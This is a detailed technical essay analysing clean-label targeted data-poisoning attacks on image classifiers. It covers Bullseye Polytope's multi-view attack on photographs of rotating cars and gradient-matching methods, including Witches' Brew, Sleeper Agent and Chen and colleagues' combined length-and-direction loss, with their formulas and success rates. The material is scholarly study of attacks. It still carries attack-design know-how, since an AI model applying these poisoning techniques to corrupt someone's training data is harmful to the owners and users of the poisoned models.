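| 1 | $2\sigma^2$ | 0% |
| 2 | $1.5\sigma^2$ | 50% |
| 3 | $1.33\sigma^2$ | 67% |
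| 4 | $1.25\sigma^2$ | 75% |
| 5 | $1.2\sigma^2$ | 80% |
| 10 | $1.1\sigma^2$ | 90% |

Going from one view to five lowers the expected squared distance by $0.8\sigma^2$, and another five views lower it by only $0.1\sigma^2$. Even an attacker with every possible photograph would be left with $\sigma^2$, because the views differ and a single aim point cannot be close to all of them. The attack's success rate also depends on where the victim's decision boundary lies and how well the poisons transfer from the surrogates, so these distances alone cannot predict it.

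The calculation assumes independent views, and Aghakhani and colleagues make the same assumption when they introduce the method. In their experiments, however, they chose views at equal steps around a turning car: every 72 degrees for five views and every 36 degrees for ten. Once the first angle is known, so are all the others. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the features of two known views, the variance of their mean is

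$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big),$$

which is $\sigma^2/N$ only when $\rho$ is zero.

Views taken at equal steps around an object can give a much more accurate estimate of the mean than the same number of independently drawn views. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the car's features trace a circle of radius 2 as it turns, so the true mean is the centre of the circle and $\sigma^2$ is 4. Two views half a turn apart are on opposite sides of the circle, so their correlation is −1 and their average is exactly the centre, which a third view can't improve.

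Equal steps can also be worse than independent draws. The left and right sides of a car look much alike. If a feature had the same value after every half turn, two opposite views would have a correlation of +1, and the attacker would learn nothing new about that feature from the second. Three views at steps of 120 degrees would help. Real feature vectors probably contain entries of both kinds, so the table is only a rough guide to the rotating-car experiments. Returns diminish in all these cases, at a rate that depends on the object and the angles.

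The circle also shows a risk in aiming at the mean. The clean cars surround its centre, so no straight boundary can put the centre on the ship side without mislabelling some training images. With only a few poisons among thousands of cars, the victim's classifier would mislabel the poisons instead. An aim point near the edge of the class, such as one unusual view, would be easier to put on the ship side. In a real feature space with hundreds of dimensions and a small training set, a linear classifier has far more freedom in where it places the boundary, and the problem may not arise. A similar problem does occur in single-target attacks. When those attacks failed, Aghakhani and colleagues usually found clean images of the target's true class close to the target, and in most of these cases the victim model also assigned a few of the poisons to that class.

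### What the convex-hull guarantee no longer covers

In the multi-target attack, the convex-hull theorem applies to $\bar z$, the average features of several photographs, and not to any single photograph. Suppose the attack works perfectly in the victim's feature space, so that the poisons' average is exactly $\bar z$ and the classifier assigns every poison to the poison class. The theorem then implies that the classifier also assigns $\bar z$ to that class.

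As in the theorem's proof, the lead $d_i$ of the poison class over another class $i$ at the mean of several points is the mean of its leads at those points:

$$d_i(\bar z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}d_i(z_n)>0 .$$

So the poison class has a positive lead on average across the known views. This is a better reason for using the mean than either theoretical argument, because a linear classifier's average score over a set of views depends only on the mean of their features.

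The average lead can be positive even when some leads are negative. If the leads at three known views are +3, +1 and −1, the average is +1 and the theorem's conclusion holds, but the victim model still labels the third view correctly. One very large lead could keep the average positive even if the attack fails on most views. With leads of +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the average is +1.2, but the model mislabels only one view in five.

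With more than two classes, the attack can fail on every known view. Suppose the poison class is "frog" and the competing classes are "car" and "truck". At the first view, "frog" scores 3 higher than "car" but 1 lower than "truck", so the model outputs "truck". At the second view, "frog" scores 3 higher than "truck" but 1 lower than "car", so the model outputs "car". On average, "frog" scores 1 higher than each of the others and wins at the mean, but neither photograph gets that label. This case is extreme, but it shows that success at the mean does not guarantee success on even one real view.

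An attacker could restore the guarantee for all the known views by making the hull contain all of them. With a fixed number of poisons, this soon becomes impossible as views are added. The hull of five poisons lies in a flat region of at most four dimensions, which can contain at most five points in general position (with no special alignment). Ten views of a car would fit only if their features all happened to lie in one such region. Averaging avoids this limit by giving up the guarantee for individual views.

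For new views, what counts is the size of the lead at the mean compared with how much the lead varies from view to view. Consider only the poison class and the true class. Let $L$ be the lead at the true mean of all views and $s$ the standard deviation of the lead across views. If $L$ is positive, a standard inequality (the one-sided form of Chebyshev's) guarantees a positive lead for a share of views of at least

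$$\frac{L^2}{L^2+s^2}.$$

That is half of all views if $L$ equals $s$, and 80% if $L$ is twice $s$. More known views bring the aim point closer to the true mean, but they do not by themselves increase $L$ or reduce $s$. Both depend on the victim's classifier and on how much its feature extractor's output for the car changes with the viewing angle.

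## What extra views added in the rotating-car experiments

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the multi-target attack on photographs of cars turning on platforms at a motor show.

### The cars and their photographs

The photographs come from the EPFL *Multi-View Car Dataset* and were taken by researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The dataset covers 20 cars at the 2008 Geneva International Motor Show. Each car made a full turn in front of a camera on a tripod, which took a picture about every 3 to 4 degrees, or roughly 100 pictures per car. The photographers changed the focal length only between cars.

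Özuysal, Lepetit and Fua, in *Pose Estimation for Category Specific Multiview Object Localization* (2009), used the pictures to train a program that finds cars in an image and estimates which way they face. The researchers worked out each car's angle from the time of the photograph, assuming the platform turned at a steady speed, so the angles are approximate.

The original car pictures measure 376 by 250 pixels. Aghakhani and colleagues shrank them to 32 by 32, about 1% as many pixels, because the models in the poisoning experiment were trained on CIFAR-10 images of that size. They chose the resizing method that gave their models the highest accuracy on the cars. They mention that the dataset gives the car's exact position in each picture, but do not say whether they cropped the pictures to the car before shrinking them. At 32 pixels across, most small details of a car disappear, and pictures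 taken a few degrees apart become very hard to tell apart. An attack on sharper images might have to overcome more differences between views.

The team attacked only the 14 of 20 cars for which the surrogate models labelled more than 90% of the pictures correctly. They reasoned that the other six would be easier to attack because the models were already unreliable on them, so including them would raise the success rate. They therefore call their results "pessimistic".

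When the models did mislabel one of these cars, they most often called it a ship. "Ship" had been the poison class in the single-target experiments, but using it again would have counted some of the models' own mistakes as successes for the attacker, so the team chose "frog" instead. This probably made the attack a little harder. In a separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with 40 trials for each pair of classes, the single-target attack got cars labeled as ships 25 times and as frogs 20 times. But the switch also weakens the argument about the six excluded cars. A car that a model tends to mistake for a ship is not necessarily easy to get labeled as a frog, and the team did not test this by attacking those cars.

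### From one known view to ten

The first version of the paper, from 2020, compared one, five and ten known views, and the version published in 2021 added two, three and four. For $N$ known views, the team took one picture every $360/N$ degrees around the car. In every case they made five poisons, each a frog picture with pixel values changed by at most about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. They used the same surrogates and eight victim networks as in the single-target experiments.

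With frozen feature extractors, the multi-target attack, which used five known views, succeeded on 49.56% of held-out views. This was over 16 percentage points higher than the single-target attack, which used one, and implies a single-target success rate of about 33%. Aghakhani and colleagues tested both on the same pictures, so the gain does not come from an easier test set. The four extra photographs reduced misses by roughly a quarter.

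When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, going from one known view to five raised the success rate by 12 percentage points for the version of Bullseye Polytope that averages over dropout. The paper does not give the two rates, but the axis labels on its graph of held-out success in this regime stop at 40%. The rate with five known views must therefore have been below 50%, and the rate with one below 38%.

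The graphs plot held-out success over 1,000 optimisation steps, with a separate curve for each number of known views. The team states the 49.56% and the gains at five views in the text, but the curves are not labelled with values, so any figure for two, three, four or ten views is an approximate reading. The team also tested ten views but based its main comparison on five and reported no gain from the second five. It would probably have reported a clear improvement, so this is weak evidence that success levels off after five views. That agrees with the earlier calculation for independent views, in which the first five photographs give 80% of the possible reduction in distance.

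With five known views, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 14 points higher than Convex Polytope's, and it ran 59 times faster. The team does not specify whether the 14 points refer to frozen extractors or to fine-tuning of the whole network. Both methods aimed at the same average of the five views but weighted the poisons differently. Bullseye Polytope already had a similar advantage on single photographs when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. The 14-point gap is therefore evidence for Bullseye Polytope's equal weights, but it is little evidence about the value of extra photographs. Testing that requires comparing five views with one using the same method.

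These rates are averages over 14 cars and eight victim networks. The large number of test pictures makes them look more precise than they are, because 100 pictures of one car are weaker evidence than pictures of 100 different cars. A few cars could have produced most of the 16-point gain. The averages also do not show whether the remaining misses fell on particular cars or particular angles, which would matter for a system that checks several frames of a passing car before choosing a label.

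### What the victim trained on

Aghakhani and colleagues leave it unclear what data the victim trained on. They write that the multi-target experiment used the same settings as the single-target one, which would mean the victim fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each of the ten classes, with the five poisons among the frog images. But in an extra paragraph in the 2021 version, the victim fine-tunes a model pretrained on CIFAR-10 on the Multi-View Car dataset.

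The car dataset has no pictures of frogs, the poison class, so a victim who fine-tuned on it alone would have had the five poisons as the only examples of that class and no examples of the other eight classes. Any correctly labelled photographs of the target car in the training data would have worked directly against the poisons. If the victim had trained on the test pictures, the experiment would not have measured success on new photographs.

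The 500 CIFAR-10 images are the more likely training set, since they supply the frogs and match the rest of the set-up. The extra paragraph may be a loose way of saying that the target cars came from a different source than the training images. In that case the victim had only about 50 car pictures to train on, and none of the target car. This helps the attacker, because clean images close to the target were the usual reason the single-target attacks failed. But a company that wants its classifier to recognise a particular car may well have photographs of that car in its training set.

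The same paragraph reports that with one known view and fine-tuning of the whole network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%. The team most likely measured these rates on the known photograph itself, not on held-out views. A rate of 51% would lie well above the highest label on the graph of held-out success for this regime, and adding the 12-point gain from five views would raise it to about 63%. The team also uses the figures to show that attacks on these cars succeed about as often as attacks on CIFAR-10 images, where the attacker knows the test image.

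If this reading is right, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 51% on the known photograph and much lower on other photographs of the same car. The size of the drop is uncertain because the text gives no exact single-target rate on those other photographs for this regime.

### Gaps between known angles

Because the team spaced the known views evenly, each additional view also brought the attacker's photographs closer to every test picture. The distances follow from the spacing:

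| Known views | Angle between neighbouring known views | Greatest distance to a held-out view | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 180° | 90° |
| 2 | 180° | 90° | 45° |
| 3 | 120° | 60° | 30° |
| 4 | 90° | 45° | 22.5° |
| 5 | 72° | 36° | 18° |
| 10 | 36° | 18° | 9° |

With five known views, every test picture was within about 36 degrees of a photograph the attacker had, so the experiment measured how well the attack works at angles between known views. An attacker who photographs a parked car from the pavement may get five pictures of one side and none of the other. The average of the pictures' features would then represent the photographed side, and the experiment does not show how often the attack would succeed on the rest of the car.

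Some held-out views were also nearly identical to known ones. Five known views have ten immediate neighbours in the sequence, each 3 to 4 degrees away, while a single known view has two. Even if the attack always succeeded on these neighbours, the eight extra ones, out of about 95 held-out pictures, would add only five to six points to the overall success rate. Near-duplicates can therefore explain at most about a third of the 16-point gain, and the rest must come from pictures further from the known views.

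Aghakhani and colleagues give only the attack's average success rate over all held-out views. A breakdown by distance from the nearest known view would be more informative. If the mean of five views captures something common to all photographs of the car, the attack should succeed about as often halfway between two known views as right beside one. If the attack works mainly near the known angles, success should dip in between. The paper also does not compare five evenly spaced views with five from a narrow range of angles, which would have separated the effect of the number of photographs from the effect of how much of the car they cover.

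Angle is an imperfect measure of how different two views look. Özuysal and colleagues' program was sometimes wrong about a car's direction by about 180 degrees, mostly because it confused the front with the back. The program used simpler image features than a deep network does, but the front and back look similar in the photographs themselves. This similarity may partly explain why a single known view already worked on about a third of the others. It also makes the case of two known views hard to interpret, since the second photograph adds less if the pair shows the front and the back than if the two views are less similar.

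### One turn in one exhibition hall

The multi-target attack is meant to cope with changes in lighting as well as angle. Özuysal and colleagues describe "significant lighting changes" in the dataset, but light and angle changed together, because a car turning under the lamps of an exhibition hall has different reflections at every angle. The experiment therefore cannot show how the attack would cope with a change in light alone, such as the same side of the car photographed at noon and at dusk.

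The camera varied even less, because a single camera on a tripod took all the pictures of a car during one turn. Its height and its distance from the platform stayed nearly the same. The known and held-out views also had the same exhibition hall in the background, although visitors may have moved about in it. The 49.56% therefore estimates the success rate when $\mathcal V$ covers only photographs from one turn in one hall.

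Chen and colleagues later used the same cars. They list only viewpoint and background as variations in the dataset, and they photographed other objects themselves to include changes in lighting.

### More photographs or more poisons

An attacker can also try to raise the success rate by adding poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues measured how much this helped in the single-target task of getting a frog labelled "ship", with frozen extractors. Each success rate in the table comes from testing 50 target photographs on eight victim networks.

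| Poisons | Share of the fine-tuning set | Success rate on the known photograph | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 28.00% | 91.92% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 42.50% | 91.76% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 49.50% | 91.67% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 57.75% | 91.60% |

In the tests of defences, the attack with 25 poisons, or 5% of the set, succeeded 75% of the time before the victim removed any images. Each extra poison therefore raised the success rate by less as the number of poisons grew, from about 7 percentage points between three and five poisons to little more than 1 point between ten and 25.

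The team first suspected that more poisons could match the target's features more closely, but adding poisons generally did not lower the attack's loss. Their other explanation is that the victim learns more from a larger group of poisons, which is also more likely to outnumber any clean images of the true class near the target. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned victim assigned 82.33% of the poisons to the poison class when there were three and 88.98% when there were ten.

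Larger changes to each poison soon stopped helping. With five poisons, the success rate was 4.50% at a perturbation bound of about 3, 33.00% at about 8, and 40.43% at about 13. It was 42.50% at about 25, the bound used in the main experiments, and tripling that bound raised it only to 43.25%. The team attributes this plateau to the same clean images near the target, which larger perturbations alone cannot overcome.

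More photographs seem to improve the aim point, while more poisons probably increase the poison class's lead around it. An attacker who has five well-spaced photographs but still misses half of the held-out views might therefore gain more from adding poisons than from adding photographs.

Doubling the poisons from five to ten raised attack success on a known picture of a frog by 15.25 points. Using five photographs instead of one raised success on new pictures of a car by 16 points. The gains are similar, but comparing them directly would require success rates on new pictures for each combination of the number of known views and the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues write that they saw the same trend with poison numbers in the multi-target attack, but they report only the single-target results.

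Adding photographs is also less risky for the attacker than adding poisons. The attacker can take more photographs of a parked car without touching the victim's data, whereas every extra poison has to get into the training set and gives the victim another chance to notice the attack. The multi-target result is important for that reason, since the attacker gained 16 points with the same number of poisons. Chen and colleagues later varied the number of known views and the poison budget separately in an attack on the same cars, and success on the target object rose with each.

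## Matching gradients when the whole model is trained

Feature averaging is much less reliable when the victim trains a network from scratch. The network learns its own features, and the poisons' mean in that feature space may be far from the mean of the known views. Training also tends to move the poisons back among the other images of their class, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' small network.

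In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) compared several attacks in one framework, changing only the objective, which is the quantity the attacker minimises. Each attack had a single target photograph and could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. On ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, Bullseye Polytope's objective succeeded in 3.75% of trials and feature collision's in 1.25%, while their own, gradient matching, succeeded in 90%. The gap was far smaller on a six-layer network, where Bullseye Polytope reached 78.75% and gradient matching 86.25%. The perturbation bound was also 32 there instead of 16, so depth may not fully explain the change.

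Bullseye Polytope has beaten gradient matching in at least one test. Aghakhani and colleagues cite the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. That was 12 percentage points higher than gradient matching. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded less than 3% of the time.

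### Copying the effect of a wrong label

A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If the attacker could add the target photograph $x_t$ to the training set under the label $y_p$, the steps on that photograph would follow the gradient

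$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_p\big).$$

An attacker who cannot control the labels has to produce this gradient in another way. Geiping and colleagues alter $k$ images of the poison class so that their average gradient resembles it:

$$g_p=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(p_j),\,y_p\big)\approx g_t .$$

Here $y_p$ is the correct label of every poison $p_j$. If the two gradients matched at all the parameter values that the victim's training passes through, each step that fitted the poisons would also train the network to give the target the wrong label.

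Gradients vary greatly in length over the course of training, so the team gave up on matching the length and matched only the direction. They minimise

$$D_{\cos}=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The attacker computes both gradients in a surrogate that has already learned from clean data, keeps its parameters fixed, and adjusts the poisons' pixels within the bound ε. Without that bound, the best single poison would be the target photograph itself.

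The last layer shows how this relates to the earlier methods. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for the weights of class $i$ is

$$\big(q_i-\mathbf 1[i=y]\big)\,\phi(x),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the stated label $y$ and 0 for every other class. Two images therefore have similar gradients in this layer if their features are similar and the network makes similar errors on them. Gradient matching includes a form of feature matching, but it also takes account of the errors and of the parameters in all the other layers.

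The formula also explains why poisons tend to have short gradients. If a network gives "frog" a probability of 95% for a frog picture, its error for that class is 0.05. If it gives "frog" a probability of 1% for the target car, its error for that wrong label is 0.99, about 20 times as large. To produce a gradient like the car's, the perturbation probably has to make the frog picture look more like a car to the surrogate, although a person still sees a frog. Training on this picture with the label "frog" then teaches the victim's network to associate some car features with frogs.

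Gradient matching also takes much less computation than MetaPoison, the earlier attack on networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training set. Their method needs one trained network and computes gradients only for the target and the poisons. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, they estimate that it takes under four hours of graphics-processor time, compared with more than 500 days for MetaPoison. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and ε at 8, their attacks on a single photograph succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18.

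### When aligned gradients are enough

Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result from optimisation to explain why the victim's ordinary training can serve the attacker. Suppose the victim takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g$ of its whole training loss, which covers clean images as well as poisons. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between $g$ and $g_t$, and let $L$ limit how fast the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. A standard bound says that the attacker's loss changes by at most

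$$-\eta\,\|g\|\,\|g_t\|\cos\gamma+\tfrac12L\eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

This is negative if the angle is below 90 degrees and the step is small enough that $\eta L<2\cos\gamma\,\|g_t\|/\|g\|$. (The ratio of the two lengths is upside down in the team's statement of the condition but correct in their proof.) If the angle also stays clearly below 90 degrees at every later step, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero.

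If training reaches a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero, the loss is flat there but not necessarily low. The team consider the condition on the angle their strongest assumption, because the attacker improves the alignment at one set of parameters, while the victim's training passes through thousands of others.

They checked the assumption by measuring the angle while a ResNet-18 trained. With poisons in the training set, the average cosine stayed positive throughout. Without poisons, it was positive in the first phase of training and then became negative, so further training on clean images made the wrong label less likely. A small positive value is enough. The average can hardly be large, because many training batches contain at most one poison.

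### Averaging the gradients of several views

For an attack on an object, the natural extension is to average the target gradient over the $N$ known views:

$$g_t=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(n)}),\,y_p\big).$$

To first order, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the poisons lowers the loss averaged over the known views by $\eta\langle g_t,g_p\rangle$. As with mean features, the average can be good even if the attack fails on some views.

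Results with unrelated targets make the idea look unpromising. When Geiping and colleagues kept the poison budget at 1% and targeted several CIFAR-10 images at once, the success rate per image fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36.25% with four. With 16 targets it was 18.12%, even with a budget of 4%. The images had nothing in common except their class, and the team conclude that each got a smaller share of the poisons.

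Views of one car should have more similar gradients, and a short calculation shows how much that could help. Suppose the gradients of all views have the same length, and any two of them have a cosine of $\rho$. The average over $N$ known views then has a cosine with the gradient of a new view of

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\tfrac1N+\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)\rho}} .$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the average's alignment with a new view is 0.5 for one known view, 0.65 for five and 0.67 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.71. If $\rho$ is zero, as it might nearly be for unrelated images, the average has no alignment with a new view, however many known views the attacker uses. Averaging therefore helps only if the gradients have a common part, and most of the benefit comes from the first few photographs.

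*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) matched a gradient averaged over many images in a backdoor attack before Chen and colleagues applied the averaged gradient to physical objects. Its target images showed different objects of one class, but all carried the same patch.

### Adding the length of the gradient

Chen and colleagues found that matching only the direction left many held-out views unaffected, and they proposed matching the length as well. One way to do this is to minimise the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients,

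$$D_{\mathrm{ED}}=\|g_t-g_p\|^2 .$$

Geiping and colleagues had tried that for a single photograph and found it weaker on ResNet-18, where it succeeded 61.25% of the time against 91.25% for the cosine loss. It was stronger only on small networks, especially thin ones with few channels in each layer. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two losses, first as a sum and then as a product:

$$D_{\mathrm{add}}=\frac{\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{ED}}}}{\|g_t\|}+D_{\cos},\qquad D_{\mathrm{mul}}=D_{\mathrm{ED}}\cdot D_{\cos}.$$

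The squared distance is usually above 10,000 on ResNet-18 and the cosine loss is at most 2, so the direction would have almost no effect on a plain sum. Dividing the squared distance by the length of the target gradient brings the two terms closer in size. The product needs no such scaling, because a 1% fall in either factor lowers the product by 1%.

Suppose the target gradient has length 10, and the poisons' average gradient has length $r$ and a cosine of 0.8 with the target gradient. The squared distance between the two gradients is $100-16r+r^2$. A small training step on the poisons with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss for the wrong label by about $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients, or $8r\eta$.

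| Length of the poison gradient | Cosine loss | Squared distance | Product loss | First-order fall in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 72 | 14.4 | $16\eta$ |
| 5 | 0.2 | 45 | 9.0 | $40\eta$ |
| 8 | 0.2 | 36 | 7.2 | $64\eta$ |
| 14 | 0.2 | 72 | 14.4 | $112\eta$ |

The cosine loss is the same in every row, although a gradient of length 5 has two and a half times the effect of one of length 2. The squared distance is smaller for length 5 than for length 2, but it reaches its minimum at length 8 and then rises, even though the effect on the target keeps growing.

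The squared distance is smallest when the length of the poison gradient equals the cosine times the length of the target gradient. For a target gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1, the best length is only 1, and the squared distance is 99, compared with 100 for poisons with no alignment and no gradient. An attacker who minimises the distance alone therefore gains little from a first improvement in direction. Direction affects both factors of the product, so the same improvement lowers the product much more.

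### What Proposition 1 proves

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for adding the length, which they call Proposition 1. It compares two sets of poisons whose average gradients, $g_a$ and $g_b$, have the same cosine with the target gradient. The second gradient, $g_b$, is closer to the target gradient in Euclidean distance, and $g_a$ is much shorter than the target gradient. The proposition states that after one training step, the wrong label has a lower loss with $g_b$ than with $g_a$, for every image $x$ whose own wrong-label gradient $g(x)$ satisfies

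$$\|g(x)-g_t\|<\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_b-g_a\rangle}{\|g_b-g_a\|}.$$

The proof begins by showing that $g_b$ is longer than $g_a$. The table shows why this requires a short $g_a$. Lengthening a gradient from 2 to 5 reduces the distance, but a gradient of length 14 would have to be shortened. To first order, a step lowers the loss on $x$ by $\eta$ times the inner product of $g(x)$ with the poison gradient, so $g_b$ lowers it more if $\langle g(x),g_b-g_a\rangle$ is positive. This product is positive when $g(x)=g_t$, and it stays positive as long as $g(x)$ is within the distance of $g_t$ that the inequality allows.

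If the two poison gradients in the example point in the same direction, the right-hand side is 0.8 times 10, or 8. Another view of the car whose gradient also has length 10 satisfies the condition if its cosine with the target gradient is above 0.68. Chen and colleagues argue that the effect can spread to "a very large area" because the target gradient is long. But if the gradients of other views are equally long, the distances between them grow in the same proportion, so whether a view satisfies the condition depends on the angle between its gradient and the target gradient.

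The 8 also does not depend on the length of the poison gradients. Lengthening a gradient without turning it increases its effect on every view by the same factor, whether the poisons make "frog" more or less likely for that view. The success rate can still rise, because a view changes its label only when the poisons' influence outweighs that of the clean cars, and longer gradients may make this happen for more views.

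The proposition covers only one step along the poisons' gradient alone, while a CIFAR-10 training run in these experiments has more than 15,000 steps, almost all dominated by clean images. The first-order approximation also ignores the curvature of the loss. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the gradient's length, so it can be 6.25 times as large for the gradient of length 5 as for the gradient of length 2, while the benefit is only 2.5 times as large. A large enough step could therefore cancel the longer gradient's advantage.

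The loss can also fall without changing the label. If the probability of "frog" rises from 1% to 20%, the loss for that label falls from about 4.6 to 1.6, but the network may still be 80% sure it sees a car. The proposition also assumes that the losses produce equal cosines, but in the team's measurements the product loss matched the direction better than the sum did, and the sum achieved the smaller distance. The proposition makes it plausible that length helps, but it can't predict which loss will cause the most views to be mislabeled.

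Some independent evidence suggests that gradient length matters. Souri and colleagues used the plain cosine loss but poisoned the images with the longest gradients in the surrogate instead of random ones. The success rate of their backdoor rose from 33.95% to 63.49%. Images with long gradients are also hard for the network to classify, so the gain may not come from length alone.

### Updating the surrogate

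Another weakness of standard gradient matching is that the attacker fits the poisons to a surrogate network trained only on clean images. The victim's network also learns from the poisons, so its gradients may be quite different. Souri and colleagues dealt with this by periodically retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data, then adjusting the poisons further using the updated network. Four rounds of retraining raised their backdoor's success rate from 63.49% to 85.27% on CIFAR-10, and two rounds raised it from 22% to 44% on ImageNet.

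Chen and colleagues use the same procedure. Based on the formula for the last layer, retraining may also help an attack on several views by making the averaged gradient depend mostly on the views that the attack still misses. In a clean surrogate, the wrong label produces a large error for every view of the car. After retraining on the poisons, the error is small for views that the surrogate already labels "frog" and remains large for the others. The mean features in the earlier method give every view equal weight, so they do not shift toward the missed views.

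Their success rate on the cars rose with the number of retraining rounds, but the attacker's computation grows in proportion to that number. On the single-photograph benchmark, retraining lowered the success rate, from 52% to 38% with the product loss and ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues say this needs further study. A single photograph has no missed views to which the gradient could shift, which might explain why retraining didn't help, but not why it lowered the success rate.

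### Ten known views and four networks

Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first step towards understanding targeted poisoning across varying physical conditions. In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues had already called their experiment the first attempt at a clean-label attack that works on unseen images of the target object. The earlier claim is better supported, since Chen and colleagues cite that experiment, use the same car photographs and split them into known and held-out views in the same way. Their contribution is to attack networks trained from scratch, using a new loss and gradients instead of features.

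In their main experiment, the attacker has ten views of a car from different angles, and the remaining 90 or so are held out for testing. The poisons make up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 500 images or a tenth of the poison class, and ε is 16. The team drew ten random combinations of car and poison class, made poisons for each, and trained eight victim networks on each poisoned set. Each victim network has the same design as the surrogate but starts from new random parameters. The table shows the average success rate on held-out views.

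| Network | Cosine | Squared distance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 30.38% | 75.43% | 82.30% | 76.48% |
| VGG11 | 75.15% | 77.30% | 80.18% | 84.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.40% | 87.29% | 88.85% | 90.13% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67.03% | 68.09% | 73.69% | 81.87% |
| Average | 63.74% | 77.03% | 81.26% | 83.23% |

Networks trained without poisons assigned at most 1.11% of the views to the poison class, so ordinary errors contribute almost nothing to these rates. With the product loss, accuracy on clean test images fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

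Even the plain cosine loss succeeded on 82.40% of new views with ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues, using the same budget, bound and network, reached only 36.25% on four unrelated images that the attacker knew. The experiments differ in other ways, including the retraining, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the gradients of different views of a car have much in common.

The product loss averages 19.49 points more than the cosine loss, which is the improvement that Chen and colleagues report in their abstract. The gain is 46.10 points on ConvNet, a small network with five convolutional layers, and this is 59% of the gains summed across the four networks. The gains on the others are 9.29 points on VGG11, 7.73 on ResNet-18 and 14.84 on MobileNet-V2. Without ConvNet, the average gain is 10.62 points, from 74.86% to 85.48%.

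A large gain on a small network fits what Geiping and colleagues had found about the squared distance. On ConvNet, all three losses that account for length did well, and the product was only a point better than the squared distance alone. On the three larger networks, the squared distance improved on the cosine loss by only 2.7 points on average, so most of the product's advantage there must come from combining length and direction.

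Gradient length seems to matter more with several views than with one. On ResNet-18, the squared distance beat the cosine loss by about 5 points in the car experiment. On the single-photograph benchmark, with a tighter bound of 8, the squared distance succeeded in 19% of trials and the cosine loss in 45%. The product loss did best on ResNet-18 in both tests. It succeeded in 52% of the benchmark trials, but with 100 trials, its 7-point lead over the cosine loss could be chance.

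The car results are also uncertain, because each rate is an average over ten combinations of car and poison class. Xu and colleagues warn that, in targeted poisoning in general, such averages can hide large differences between targets. But the product loss beat the cosine loss on all four networks, which would be unlikely if the two were equally effective.

The first version of the paper also included a baseline that matched mean features instead of gradients, with success rates from 15% to 48%. This baseline failed less completely than it had in the single-photograph comparison on ResNet-18, but its highest rate was still well below the 67% or more that the cosine loss reached on the three larger networks.

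These rates cannot be compared directly with the 49.56% that Aghakhani and colleagues reported for the same cars, because the victim's extractor was frozen in that experiment. The share of poisons was 1% in both cases, but the later work used a hundred times as many.

### More views or a better loss

The comparison of losses does not measure the value of extra photographs, because the team gives the attacker ten views whichever loss is used. Their algorithm allows one loss to replace another with everything else unchanged. The cosine column therefore shows gradient matching with ten views, not the original single-photograph attack. It apparently uses the same retraining as the other columns, so the 19.49 points measure the effect of the loss alone.

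In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the product loss and varied the number of known views. Success on held-out views rose with that number. They present the result in a graph, without numbers in the text, so the gain per photograph is uncertain. They also report it only for their own method, so it is unclear whether an attacker using the cosine loss would gain as much from the same photographs. A better loss could reduce the need for extra views, or it could make better use of them. Testing this would require running each loss with one, five and ten views and the same number of poisons.

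The earlier test of single views also suggests this, since those poisons worked mainly near the one angle the attacker knew. So both changes appear to help, but a published figure exists only for the effect of the loss.

The success rate also rose with the poison budget. The team call the attack's performance decent even with a budget of 0.2% of the training set (100 images). The perturbation bound, ε, mattered more than the budget, and the attack performed well only when ε was 8 or above.

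### Larger images and other objects

Chen and colleagues repeated the car experiment with larger images from 100 ImageNet classes. They used only five cars, all of which the network classified as "sports car" from every side, because ImageNet has several classes for cars and a network may assign different views of one car to different classes. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the images with ε set to 8.

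With ResNet-18, the product loss succeeded on 56.16% of held-out views and the cosine loss on 48.41%, a gain of 7.75 points that is almost the same as on CIFAR-10 with that network. The sum reached 45.13%, and the squared distance alone only 16.53%. The squared distance may have done poorly because the tighter bound probably makes the gradients harder to align, and when they are poorly aligned, this loss decreases little as their direction improves. With 100 classes of similar size, the budget of 0.5% of the images is about half of the poison class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10.

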